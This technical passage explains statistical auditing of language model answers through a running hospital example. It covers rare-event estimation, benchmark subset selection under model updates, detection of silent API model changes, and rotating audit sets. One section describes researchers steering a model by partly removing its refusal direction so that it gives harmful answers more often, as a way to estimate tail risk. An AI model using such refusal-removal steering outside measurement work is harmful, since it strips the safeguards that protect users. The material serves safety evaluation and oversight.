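Experts who review flagged answers can only find errors already in the pool, and a pool with one answer per question shows little of what the model might say. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

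A few questions may also be much riskier than the rest. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports no failures in three samples for 81.7% of its prompt-model pairs, and a small subset accounted for most of the failures. If one of the hospital's questions produces a serious error, sampling more answers to it takes little effort.

*Importance sampling* estimates the probability of a rare event by drawing from an altered distribution in which the event is common, then correcting for the change with the importance weights described earlier. Suppose an altered model gives a dangerous answer half the time, and each dangerous answer is 5,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. Each dangerous answer then has a weight of 1/5,000. If 250 of 500 samples are dangerous, the estimated probability that the original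 model gives a dangerous answer is (250/5,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. Drawing 500 samples directly from the original model would probably produce no dangerous answers.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) applied this idea to inputs. They estimated how often a random input would make a chosen token the top prediction of transformers with one, two and four layers. Using about four billion random inputs, they measured true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model calls.

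Their Metropolis-Hastings estimator draws inputs from

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\exp\left(\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right)$$

where *p* is the original input distribution, *M*ₜ(*x*) is the model's score for the target token, and *T* controls how strongly the search favours high scores. A random walk explores this distribution. At each step it picks a position in the input, uses the gradient of the target's score to propose a promising replacement token, and then accepts or rejects the change. After a burn-in, the method averages the importance weights of the inputs that produce the target, counting the others as zero. This estimator did best on the larger models, and a simpler one that treats each token separately did best on the smaller ones. Both beat methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations, which in turn beat random sampling.

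Such a search works only if it finds an input that produces the target. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest targets the search often finds none and returns an estimate of zero, which is not evidence of safety. They instead search the model's activations through a series of less rare intermediate stages. This method fails less often, but it relies on a fitted approximation to how the activations are distributed.

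Angell and colleagues moved from single tokens to whole answers. To make harmful answers more common, they steer the model by changing its hidden states, for example by partly removing the direction associated with refusal. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers but also makes the sample weights more uneven, so they can blend the steered model with the original or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

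Importance sampling would reduce the number of answers the hospital has to generate, but not the time experts spend reviewing them. A language model judged all the samples in the study, and pharmacists with a budget of 100 reviews could not read 500 answers to even one question. They could check a random selection of the judge's verdicts. The hospital would also need access to the model's weights and a steering direction that makes the model commit dosing errors it would otherwise rarely make. In the study's closest test, which used 20 leading questions that invited made-up facts, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. The estimates also depend heavily on wording. For Llama-3.1-8B, one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated harm probability of about 1 in 8 million, while one of the request's 25 paraphrases had 28%. A precise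 estimate for one question is therefore a poor guide to the rate across all the questions patients might ask.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that generates many answers in parallel from the original model, without steering it. The method pauses at intervals to group the unfinished answers, first by the model's hidden states and later by a harm score. It then copies answers in small groups and drops some from large ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. If 4 of 100 equally weighted unfinished answers look risky and are copied until there are 50, each of the 50 has a weight of 0.04/50 = 0.0008. The final estimate is unbiased even if the grouping is poor.

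With 1,024 samples per run on Llama-3.1-8B, the average estimates of Liu, Didier and colleagues were off by 14% to 26% in three categories of harm, compared with 31% to 129% for the steered-model method, which had looked better in its original study. The new method can also be unreliable with small samples. On a story prompt with a true probability of about 1 in 80,000, its best version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and estimates from separate runs varied by more than the true probability.

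The new method has its clearest advantage when the definition of failure widens. On another story prompt, the researchers lowered the harm threshold after generating the samples. The steered-model method's error grew from 3% to 58% because it had concentrated on the original kind of failure, while the best versions of the new method stayed within about 3%. If the pharmacists might later decide that a missing warning also counts as a serious error, samples from the original model are the safer choice.

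Sometimes proving that a risk exists is enough. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for harmful answers to a prompt and add up the probabilities the model assigns to them. The total can't exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, so it is a guaranteed lower limit. By contrast, when a sample contains no harmful answers, a standard confidence interval has a lower limit of zero. The search method gives no upper limit, because it may have missed other harmful answers.

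### Dividing the budget

The hospital can reserve part of its 100 reviews for a representative sample and use the rest on flagged answers. The table uses the judge from the earlier example and assumes that 8% of all answers fail in some way and 0.1% contain a serious error. The hospital draws the representative sample at random from the whole pool and the remaining answers at random from the 200 flagged ones.

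| Representative reviews | Flagged reviews | Standard error of the 8% failure rate | Upper limit if the representative part has no serious errors | Chance of finding a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2.7 points | 3.0% | 10% |
| 80 | 20 | 3.0 points | 3.7% | 61% |
| 70 | 30 | 3.2 points | 4.2% | 75% |
| 50 | 50 | 3.8 points | 5.8% | 91% |
| 0 | 100 | No estimate | No limit | Over 99% |

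The first 20 or 30 flagged reviews greatly improve the chance of finding a serious error, with little loss of precision. Moving 30 reviews to flagged answers raises that chance from 10% to 75% and adds half a point to the standard error. Moving another 20 adds slightly more to the standard error than the first 30 did, but raises the chance by only 16 points. A 70/30 split is a reasonable start for a hospital that wants both a failure rate and a list of errors to fix. If the first 30 flagged answers contain nothing serious, the judge may be poor at spotting such errors, and trying another judge makes sense before moving more reviews.

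Kernel thinning could help choose the representative part, but the simple upper limit in the table would then no longer apply. The pharmacists should review both parts in one shuffled list, without knowing which answers the judge flagged, so that they apply the same standard to both. The hospital should then calculate the failure rate from the representative part alone, or include the verdicts on flagged answers, weighted by each answer's known chance of selection.

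## How a new model version breaks the match

Suppose the hospital has its 100 verdicts and an estimated failure rate of 8%, and three months later the developer replaces the model. The hospital could use the old verdicts to estimate the new version's failure rate. Or it could put the same 100 questions to the new version and have pharmacists review the new answers, which costs as much as the first audit. In both cases the audit set has to represent the new version's outputs, and a close match to the old pool doesn't guarantee that.

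### Prompts, outputs and verdicts

A failure rate depends on the mix of prompts, on the outputs the model gives to each prompt, and on the rule the experts use to judge them:

$$p=\sum_{x} D(x)\sum_{y} M(y\mid x)\,v(x,y)$$

Here *D*(*x*) is the share of prompts that are *x*, *M*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model answers *x* with *y*, and *v*(*x*, *y*) is the verdict on that answer. Replacing the model changes *M*. *D* and *v* can change around the same time, for instance if patients trust the new version with harder questions or the pharmacists tighten their standards.

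The table applies invented changes to the hospital's earlier figures, in which 20% of questions concern dosage and the model fails on 32% of those and 2% of the rest.

| Change | New failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Dosage questions rise from 20% to 30% of the total | 11% |
| The new version fails on 20% of dosage questions instead of 32% | 5.6% |
| Pharmacists start to fail answers with no safety warning, which removes 5% of the passes | 12.6% |
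| All three | 12% |

In the last row, the model has improved, but the failure rate is 1.5 times as high as before. A hospital that looked only at the total would probably blame the new version.

### The distance between versions

The MMD obeys the triangle inequality. Write *A* for the audit set, *P* for the old pool and *Q* for the prompts and outputs of the new version. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}(A,Q)\;\le\;\mathrm{MMD}(A,P)+\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)$$

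This holds because, for any function with norm at most 1, the gap between its averages over *A* and *Q* is the gap between *A* and *P* plus the gap between *P* and *Q*. Neither of these two gaps can exceed the corresponding MMD.

Suppose a random audit set has an MMD of 0.10 to the old pool, thinning reduces this to 0.03, and the MMD between the old and new versions is 0.15. The upper bound on the audit set's MMD to the new version then falls from 0.25 to 0.18. Thinning cuts the distance to the old pool by 70% but the bound by only 28%. Even an audit set that matched the old pool perfectly would still be 0.15 from the new version.

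The typical case is less favourable still. If every item is equally likely to be selected, the audit set's random mismatch doesn't tend to point towards or away from the new version, so the squared distances add on average. The random set then typically lies √(0.10² + 0.15²) = 0.18 from the new version, and the thinned set lies 0.15 from it. By the same inequality, a set within 0.03 of the old pool must be at least 0.12 from the new version, so a set that matches the old version very closely can't also match the new one well.

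Ling and colleagues use the same inequality to justify BestRand, which matches a subset to a preliminary sample instead of the whole benchmark. The distance between that sample and the benchmark shrinks as the sample grows, but collecting more old outputs doesn't reduce the distance between the hospital's two model versions.

A change in the verdict rule needs a term of its own. If *d* is the share of the new version's outputs on which the old and new rules disagree, the old audit's failure rate differs from the new one by at most

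$$\|v\|\,\bigl(\mathrm{MMD}(A,P)+\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)\bigr)+d$$

where *v* is the old rule. In the table above, the stricter rule on its own makes *d* equal to 4.6 percentage points. No kernel on texts can detect this, because the texts are the same.

Under a kernel that compares only prompts, two model versions given the same prompts are at distance zero, even if every answer has changed. The verdict depends on the answers, so it isn't in that kernel's function space and the bound doesn't apply to it.

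### How an audit set goes out of date

Old verdicts no longer apply when the new version gives different answers from the ones they describe. Suppose it fixes three quarters of the old failures but gets 5% of the previously good answers wrong. The failure rate falls from 8% to 6.6%, so the old figure is still close. But developers who worked from the old list of failures would mostly be working on problems that are already fixed, and they would miss the 70% of the new version's failures that are on questions where the old answer passed.

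Patients may also bring new kinds of questions. If the new version can read photographs, 15% of messages might soon contain a picture of a pill or a label. With a 30% failure rate on those and 8% on everything else, the overall rate would be 11.3%. The 100 old questions include no photographs, so the pharmacists would not detect the increase by reviewing fresh answers to all of them, and reweighting the verdicts would not help. Reweighting can correct for a change in the proportions of familiar questions. If dosage questions go from 20% to 30% of the total, the hospital can give each dosage verdict an importance weight of 1.5 and each other verdict a weight of 0.875.

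Some evidence on this comes from whole benchmarks. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) picks a few benchmarks on which to run a new model and predicts its other scores from the correlations among earlier models. One experiment hid a group of related benchmarks, such as one type of task for text-embedding models, and then chose five from the remainder by facility location, the coverage method described earlier. On four of six collections of scores, the chosen five did not predict the hidden group better than five random benchmarks by more than chance could explain. The method beat random choice on the other two, where one general ability affected scores in all the groups.

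Smola then gave the selection method the old models' scores on the hidden group, but still excluded that group's benchmarks from selection. In one collection, this raised the share of variance explained from 56% to 61%. So a selection made before a new kind of question appears may be no better than a random one for that kind of question, and fixing this requires at least some results on it.

The new version can also behave in ways that appear nowhere in the old pool, so no selection or weighting of old answers can represent them, as with the new dosing error in the earlier example. Suppose the new version starts to recommend online pharmacies, which the old one never did, and 4% of its answers link to a pharmacy that doesn't exist. The MMD may barely reflect this change. If the answers with links are nearly identical to one another and unlike anything in the old pool, they guarantee a distance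 of only 0.04 between the new version and any reweighted version of the old pool. That is small next to the 0.15 in the earlier example, even though the failure rate has risen by 4 points. Experts would find the problem by reviewing the new version's answers to the old questions, since about four in 100 would contain such a link.

The features used for matching can stop being related to the errors when the model changes. Balancing by topic helped because the old version failed much more often on dosage questions. If the new version fails on 5% of both kinds, a set with exactly 20 dosage questions has a standard error of 2.2 points, the same as a random set, so balancing does no harm but no longer improves the estimate. The hospital would be worse off if it had used the old failure rates to decide to review more dosage questions. Reviewing 50 of each kind and weighting the verdicts would still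 give an unbiased estimate, but with a standard error of 2.5 points.

The most dangerous way to use an old pattern is to calculate the overall failure rate from it. Under the old version, that rate was exactly a quarter of the rate on dosage questions. A hospital that knew this could have reviewed 100 dosage answers and divided their failure rate by four to estimate the overall rate with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, less than half that of a random audit. Under the new version, the same calculation gives 1.25% on average when the true rate is 5%. Reviewing more answers wouldn't correct the error, because the overall rate is no longer a quarter of the dosage rate.

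A fixed audit set can also leak into training. Suppose the hospital sends its 100 questions and the pharmacists' corrections to the developer, who trains the next version on them. That version might pass all 100 and still fail on 8% of the other questions. The failure rate over the whole pool would fall only to 7.92%, but the audit's estimate would be zero. An MMD computed from the questions would not change.

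Smola simulated leaks by inflating one benchmark's scores for some of the models. When the scores of 30% of the models were raised by a fifth of the score range, facility location never included the inflated benchmark in its first five choices. A method based on entropy, which favours benchmarks whose scores are hard to predict from the others, included it in 90% of the runs on one collection. This experiment tests whether a method avoids a benchmark that has already leaked. The hospital's questions would leak after the selection, too late for the selection rule to exclude them.

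### Tests on newer and stronger models

Benchmark studies cover only part of this, because they change the model but keep the questions and answer key fixed. They correspond to a hospital that asks the new version its old questions and reviews the new answers.

Ling and colleagues tested BestRand and competing methods on models newer than any used to build the subsets. In other tests, the scored models were stronger than those used to build the subsets, or came from different model families. Each subset contained 20% of the questions. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

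| Method | Older to newer | Weaker to stronger | Stronger to weaker | New families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BestRand | 1.73 | 1.74 | 1.61 | 1.70 |
| Random sampling | 2.01 | 2.02 | 1.78 | 1.97 |
| ZipBench | 2.15 | 2.43 | 2.30 | 2.16 |
| TinyBenchmarks | 2.27 | 2.46 | 3.03 | 2.20 |
| Anchor Points | 8.23 | 5.63 | 6.96 | 7.26 |
| SparseEval (neural network) | 11.71 | 16.43 | 21.59 | 11.87 |

Every method that learns item profiles or a prediction formula from old score records did worse than random sampling in every column. BestRand, which uses old scores only to check that a subset's averages match, had 10% to 14% lower error than random sampling.

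The table is good evidence that BestRand keeps most of its advantage as models change. It is weaker evidence that the change hurt the other methods, because most of the losing methods had already trailed random sampling at this subset size in the ordinary tests described earlier.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) give a clearer before-and-after comparison in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. Their main method picks questions whose results are highly informative about a model's overall score but not about one another. It then fits a regression that predicts the overall score from those results. They used 30 models to choose 10% of the questions on seven benchmarks. In the ordinary test, they predicted the scores of models similar to those 30. In the harder tests, they drew the 30 from the weakest half or the weakest 70% of models and predicted the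 scores of the strongest 30%. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points.

| Method | Similar models | Weakest half to strongest 30% | Weakest 70% to strongest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative questions with regression | 1.9 | 11.4 | 8.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, with regression | 2.3 | 11.2 | 8.5 |
| TinyBenchmarks | 2.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 | 11.7 | 10.1 |
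| Random sampling | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Random sampling with bias correction | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

The method that was most accurate on similar models had nearly six times its usual error on the strongest models. On similar models, it ranked about 8% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 12% for random sampling. When the 30 models came from the weakest half, it got 24% of pairs wrong, while random sampling stayed at 12%.

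The errors on the strongest models look like a consistent bias. When errors scatter in a bell curve, the average absolute error is about 80% of the root-mean-square error, as it was on similar models. On the strongest models the ratio was 93%, which suggests that the method missed most of them by a similar amount. Bowyer and colleagues noticed a milder bias in their ordinary tests, where the regression scored the best models too low and the worst too high.

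The bias-corrected method was the only one to beat random sampling in the harder tests, and its small lead could be due to chance. It asks the new model randomly chosen questions and applies the prediction-powered correction described earlier, using the old models' results as the predictor. As *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes, a bad predictor makes such an estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. This protection against bias made the method less accurate in the ordinary test, where its error was more than 50% larger than that of the best regression.

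These tests are severe because the gap between the weaker half of a leaderboard and its top third is much larger than the change from a routine update. The hospital shouldn't expect errors of 11 points from a single new version, though several years of updates might add up to a gap that large.

### Selection from hidden states

In *Learning More from Less*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a method that holds up better over time. They record the hidden states of ten old models as each finishes answering a question, and train a small network to compress these into 32 numbers that predict whether the answer is right. They average each question's numbers over the ten models, group the questions into clusters and pick the question nearest each cluster's centre. The new model only has to answer the chosen questions, so nobody needs access to its internals.

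For the test over time, they drew the ten models from the 30 oldest available and predicted all the newer ones, using 30 questions from each of five benchmarks.

| Method | Rank correlation | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.853 | 5.0 |
| Random sampling | 0.845 | 6.0 |
| TinyBenchmarks | 0.835 | 4.9 |
| Anchor Points | 0.797 | 11.0 |

When the models were split at random, the hidden-state method had a rank correlation of 0.868 and an error of 4.9 points, so working with old models made it only slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues describe this as robustness to temporal shift, which seems fair, but the method is only very slightly better than random sampling at ranking models.

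TinyBenchmarks had lower error than random sampling here but higher error in the other two studies. The number of questions probably explains much of the difference. With 30 questions, random sampling is off by six points on average, so a method with some bias can still be more accurate if it reduces the scatter. Random sampling's error is small when there are hundreds of questions, which makes the same bias a serious disadvantage.

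The hospital's 100 reviews are somewhere in between. Suppose a fitted method halves the variance of the audit, which reduces the error from 2.7 points to 1.9. The method remains better than random sampling as long as its bias under the new version stays below 1.9 points. With 1,000 reviews, the bias would have to stay below 0.6 points.

### Predictions that only follow the trend

In three collections, Smola also used older models to choose which five benchmarks to run, then predicted newer models' scores on the others. The predictions explained 72% to 74% of the variance when the benchmarks were chosen by facility location, and 38% to 66% when they were chosen at random.

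Those figures make the predictions look better than they are, because they measure errors against the old models' average. If newer models score higher overall, a method looks more accurate just for predicting that rise. Measured against the new models' own average, facility location explained 37% of the variance in one of the three collections, 31 percentage points less than when Smola split the same models at random. In a fourth collection, where new models scored far above old ones, no method did better at one cutoff date than assigning every new model the new models' average score, and facility location did much worse.

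A hospital could make the same mistake. If each new version fails less often than the one before, an audit method that predicts a steady decline in failures will look accurate for several versions, but it won't predict a version that reverses the trend. Smola used one split for each date and does not establish how quickly a selection becomes outdated.

### Why some selections survive

The methods that stayed accurate based their estimates on the new model's results. BestRand and random sampling take a plain average of those results, and the bias-corrected method uses them to measure its error. Zhang and colleagues fit a new prediction line for every model they score, using that model's answers to the chosen questions. The regressions that failed on the strongest models reused a fixed formula from the old models, as the hospital does when it divides the dosage failure rate by four.

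Anchor Points uses no regression, but it carries over fixed weights. If every old model failed the same 40% of the questions, those questions have identical records, and one may be chosen to represent them all. A stronger model will get some of them right and some wrong, so its estimated score can be off by tens of points, depending on which question the method picked.

The old models' range of ability also matters, apparently more than who made them. When Bowyer and colleagues held out a whole family of models but kept a broad range of ability among the other 30, their main method's error hardly changed, at 1.9 points. Zhang and colleagues found that building the subset from strong models alone raised the error from 4.9 points to 9.2. Using weak models alone raised it only to 5.5 but lowered the rank correlation from 0.87 to 0.80.

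A selection can stay stable even when its predictions get worse. When Smola held out families of text-embedding models, the five chosen benchmarks barely changed, but they explained an average of only 62% of the variance in the held-out family's other scores, compared with 77% in ordinary tests.

Kernel thinning should still work for a new model version if the hospital matches on the questions, reviews the new version's answers and takes a plain average. As long as patients keep asking the same mix of questions, the match on question features is exactly as good for the new version as for the old, although those features may explain more or less of the experts' verdicts. If the hospital matched on the old version's answers, the match may not hold, because the new version's answers to the selected questions may not be typical of its answers overall.

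Reusing the same 100 questions carries over the chance error from the first selection. Successive versions then share the common shift described earlier, so averaging the results of several audits won't remove it.

Full kernel thinning with swaps can also leave the same gap in every audit. In the earlier example of eight common topics and ten unusual drugs, the best-matched set contained none of the 400 questions about those drugs. If the old version answered them well and the new version gets all 400 wrong, the failure rate rises by 4 points, but the fixed set will show no change however often the pharmacists review it. A fresh random set would almost certainly include at least one of those questions.

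## Detecting a shift and renewing the audit set

A hospital that uses a model run by an outside company may not hear about every change to it. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, monitored 53 commercial language model services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter model to a different model with 14 billion. The hospital can look for such changes by comparing outputs, which takes no expert time. If it finds one, it must decide how much of the old audit to keep.

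### The two-sample test

The MMD can compare two model versions just as it compares a subset with a pool. The hospital asks both versions the same questions several times and computes the MMD between the two sets of answers. It has to collect the old version's answers before the switch.

This MMD will rarely be zero even if nothing has changed, because a model sampled twice gives different answers. To estimate how large it would be by chance, the hospital pools the two versions' answers to each question, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the MMD. It repeats this about a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are at least as large as the original, it concludes that the versions differ. This test will wrongly flag an unchanged model about one time in 20.

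Suppose the hospital asks each version four times for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol. The kernel is 1 for two answers with the same dose and 0 otherwise. The old version answers 4 g every time and the new one 8 g every time. There are 70 ways to divide the eight answers into two groups of four, and only the original split and its mirror image separate the doses completely. The p-value, which is the share of splits with an MMD at least as large as the original, is 2/70, or 2.9%. If the new version had answered 8 g three times and 4 g once, the p-value would be 10/70, or 14%. Evidence adds up across questions, so three questions that all showed this weaker pattern would together give a p-value of 0.3%.

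If the hospital has only one answer to each question from each version, it needs a kernel that also compares answers to different questions. Otherwise, swapping the two labels doesn't change the MMD. With the broader kernel, the hospital tosses a coin for each question to decide whether to swap its labels. This test can find a change in the answers' average features, but it misses changes that cancel out across questions.

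Both versions answer the same questions in this test, so it can't detect a change in what patients ask. The hospital can check for that with a separate test that compares last quarter's questions with this quarter's.

Carrell and colleagues note that a test with *n* items per sample can detect an MMD of order 1/√*n*, and that no MMD test can improve on this rate. Leaving constants aside, the detectable MMD is 0.01 with 10,000 answers from each version and 0.1 with 100. They also analyse a faster test, Compress Then Test, which thins the data in batches and then shuffles the thinned batches. In a physics experiment with 16,384 observations per sample, Compress Then Test detected differences as reliably as the exact test in a fraction of the time. The hospital's pools are small enough for the exact test, but a busier service might need the faster one.

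### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) first applied this test to commercial language model services in *Model Equality Testing*. Their kernel counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Their simulations used 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with an average of ten samples per prompt. The test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model with a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%. It was much less likely to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. It could also detect a small amount of further training on code, even though the prompts were unrelated to code.

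In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers than the published weights did. Each test cost less than a dollar. One company's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the published model about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

### Missed changes and false alarms

Later studies found that the test often misses small changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reported power below 20% for detecting 8-bit compression of smaller models. For larger models, power fell to about 5%, the false alarm rate, when only 20% of the answers came from the compressed version. Real faults can also affect only some requests. According to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected for weeks and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet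 4 at their peak.

The test can also raise an alarm when the model hasn't changed. It rejected one service every time in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. This shifted every character by one position, so the kernel found few matches. Restoring the space lowered the rejection rate to 21%. When the same model ran on a different type of graphics processor, the test rejected it 8% to 14% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

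A kernel on embeddings would probably ignore a missing space, but differences in serving software can also change the words. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR* that rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. They cite an experiment in which one model, always choosing its most likely next token, gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests. In their own tests, one standard software package changed a model's outputs about as much as a form of compression did. They let the user decide which differences are acceptable, then set the alarm threshold using outputs from several acceptable set-ups. The hospital could similarly collect the old version's answers on several days and measure how far apart those sets are.

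Newer methods can detect model changes much more cheaply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the letter "x" and records the probabilities of the reply's first token. The paper measures accuracy as the chance that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. On a set of mostly small changes, the method's accuracy was 0.915, and Model Equality Testing's was 0.670. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146. However, the method needs token probabilities, and only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on one large marketplace provided them.

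Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detect a change in a model using only the text of its replies. They look for short prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token, so that the model, even on its most predictable setting, sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie. With five such prompts and three samples of each, they reached an accuracy of 0.9, while Model Equality Testing reached 0.61 at a similar cost.

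In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick a letter, number or colour and compare how often it picks each option. Their test reliably distinguished between 16 recent models with 250 requests, which cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. Changing settings such as the hidden instructions could also trigger the test, even when the model stayed the same.

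These checks take little effort and work well for detecting unannounced changes to a model. But the number a model picks most often can change without its advice to patients getting any better or worse.

### A changed model and a changed failure rate

A detected change may not affect any verdict. If the new version ends each answer with "Ask your pharmacist if you are unsure", any reasonable test will detect the change, but the pharmacists may pass and fail the same answers as before. Gao and colleagues compared their MMD with differences in accuracy on programming problems, and one explained only 39% of the variance in the other. Some pairs of versions that failed nearly every problem had a large MMD because they failed in different ways.

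Conversely, the test may miss a change that matters. Suppose the new version changes 4 g to 8 g in 1% of all answers, and the kernel gives the correct and incorrect answers a similarity of 0.96. The failure rate rises by one percentage point, but the MMD between the versions is at most 0.01 × √(2 − 2 × 0.96), or about 0.003. That is well below the 0.01 that the test might detect with 10,000 answers from each version.

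A kernel built on an automated judge's scores is more relevant to the audit. The hospital has the judge score both versions' answers to the 10,000 questions and compares the averages. If the judge flags 10% of the old answers and 11% of the new ones, the difference has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, or less if the judge tends to flag answers to the same questions both times. This comparison can detect only changes that affect the judge's scores. Finding no difference is some reassurance, but it doesn't justify applying the old verdicts to the new version.

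### Fresh questions and a new selection

The most reliable remedy is a new audit. The hospital collects recent questions, has the new version answer them, and selects 100 answers for review. Selecting takes minutes, but the reviews cost another $8,600. A new audit covers new kinds of questions and errors, at least when they are common enough to appear among 100 answers. The other remedies are meant to cost less or to measure the change more precisely.

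### Reweighting old verdicts

Reusing the old verdicts with importance weights costs nothing in expert time, but it reduces precision. The usual measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted verdicts that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose a topic made up 10% of the old questions and makes up 55% of the new ones. The ten old verdicts on that topic each get a weight of 5.5, and the other 90 each get 0.5. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to 325, so the effective sample size is 10,000/325, or about 31. With a failure rate of 8%, the standard error rises from 2.7 percentage points to 4.9. The formula assumes that verdicts vary equally in both groups. If the model fails most often on the growing topic, the standard error rises further.

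Smaller shifts reduce the effective sample size much less. In the earlier example, where dosage questions went from 20% to 30% of the total, it is still 94.

If the model hasn't changed, the hospital can also reuse part of the old audit. In the 55% example, it could keep the ten verdicts on the growing topic and a random 45 of the other 90, then pay for 45 new reviews on the growing topic. That gives 100 equally weighted verdicts for $3,870.

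These weights correct only for a change in the mix of questions. If the model itself has changed, the hospital also has to weight each old answer by the ratio of its probabilities under the two versions. This ratio compounds with every token. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently at each position. Over 300 tokens, the variance of the log weight is 300 × 0.01 = 3. If the log weights follow a bell curve, the effective sample size is the actual number of verdicts multiplied by *e* to the power of minus that variance. The hospital's 100 verdicts would then have an effective sample size of about five, or 74 if the answers were 30 tokens long.

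The weights in any one sample usually look more even than this, because the few answers with the largest weights are rarely in it. An effective sample size calculated from 100 long answers therefore tends to be too high. Reweighting is useful when the questions change, but it is rarely practical for a new model version if the answers are longer than a sentence or two.

### A set that can cope with several shifts

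The hospital could also choose its audit set with future shifts in mind. Tanaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) do this for training data in *Distributionally Robust Coreset Selection under Covariate Shift*. They let the importance weights of the data points vary within a fixed distance of equal weighting. For any subset, they calculate an upper limit on the error of a classifier trained on it under the worst weights in that range. They then choose a subset greedily to keep this limit low.

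Their method needs labels for every training example, which the hospital doesn't have. It also covers only small shifts, because they assume a distance of at most 1, where distance is the square root of the summed squared changes in the weights. In a pool of 10,000, this limit would let the share of dosage questions rise from 20% to only about 20.4%. A rise to 30% would require a distance of 25.

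Stratified sampling is a simpler way to prepare for larger shifts. Suppose the hospital thinks dosage questions might grow from 20% to as much as 50% of the total. The table shows the standard error of the estimated overall failure rate, in percentage points, when the hospital reviews a fixed number of answers from each group, dosage and non-dosage, and weights the groups by their current shares. The failure rates are still 32% for dosage answers and 2% for the rest.

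| Reviews | Dosage share stays at 20% | Dosage share rises to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dosage, 80 other | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| 50 dosage, 50 other | 2.1 | 3.4 |

Reviewing 50 of each is better in both cases. But if the dosage share stays at 20%, an even split is less precise than a proportional sample whenever the variance of the dosage verdicts is less than four times that of the others. For example, it would be slightly less precise if a new version failed on 7% of dosage answers and 2% of the rest. This kind of protection needs no extra reviews, but it covers only shifts that the hospital anticipated when it chose the groups.

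### Keeping some questions and replacing the rest

Survey organisations often want to measure both the current level of something, such as unemployment, and how much it has changed. Many use a *rotating panel*, in which some people stay from one round to the next and new people replace the others. The US Current Population Survey, for instance, interviews a household for four months, skips eight, then interviews it for four more. The people who stay allow direct comparison over time, and the new ones keep the sample up to date.

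An audit set can work in the same way. For each question it keeps, the hospital already has a verdict on the old version's answer and pays for one on the new version's. If the two versions' verdicts have variances *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² and a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average difference over *m* kept questions is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{m}$$

If each version gets separate questions, the last term disappears. Keeping the same questions therefore helps measure change when the two versions tend to fail on the same ones.

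In the earlier comparison, the old version fails 8% of the time and the new one fails 6%. Suppose 4% of questions go from fail to pass, 2% go from pass to fail, and 4% fail both times. The correlation is then 0.55. With 100 kept questions, the difference has a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with 3.6 for separate audits, which would need about 218 reviews of each version to reach 2.4. Even that is too large to establish a two-point improvement.

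The gain is much smaller when the new version fails on different questions. In the previous section's example, the new version fixed three quarters of the old failures and got 5% of the previously good answers wrong, so the correlation between the two versions' failures is only 0.22. The table shows the standard error of the difference, in percentage points, for both cases and different numbers of kept questions. Each version gets 100 reviews, and the kept and replaced questions are weighted by their precision.

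| Questions kept | Correlation 0.55 | Correlation 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
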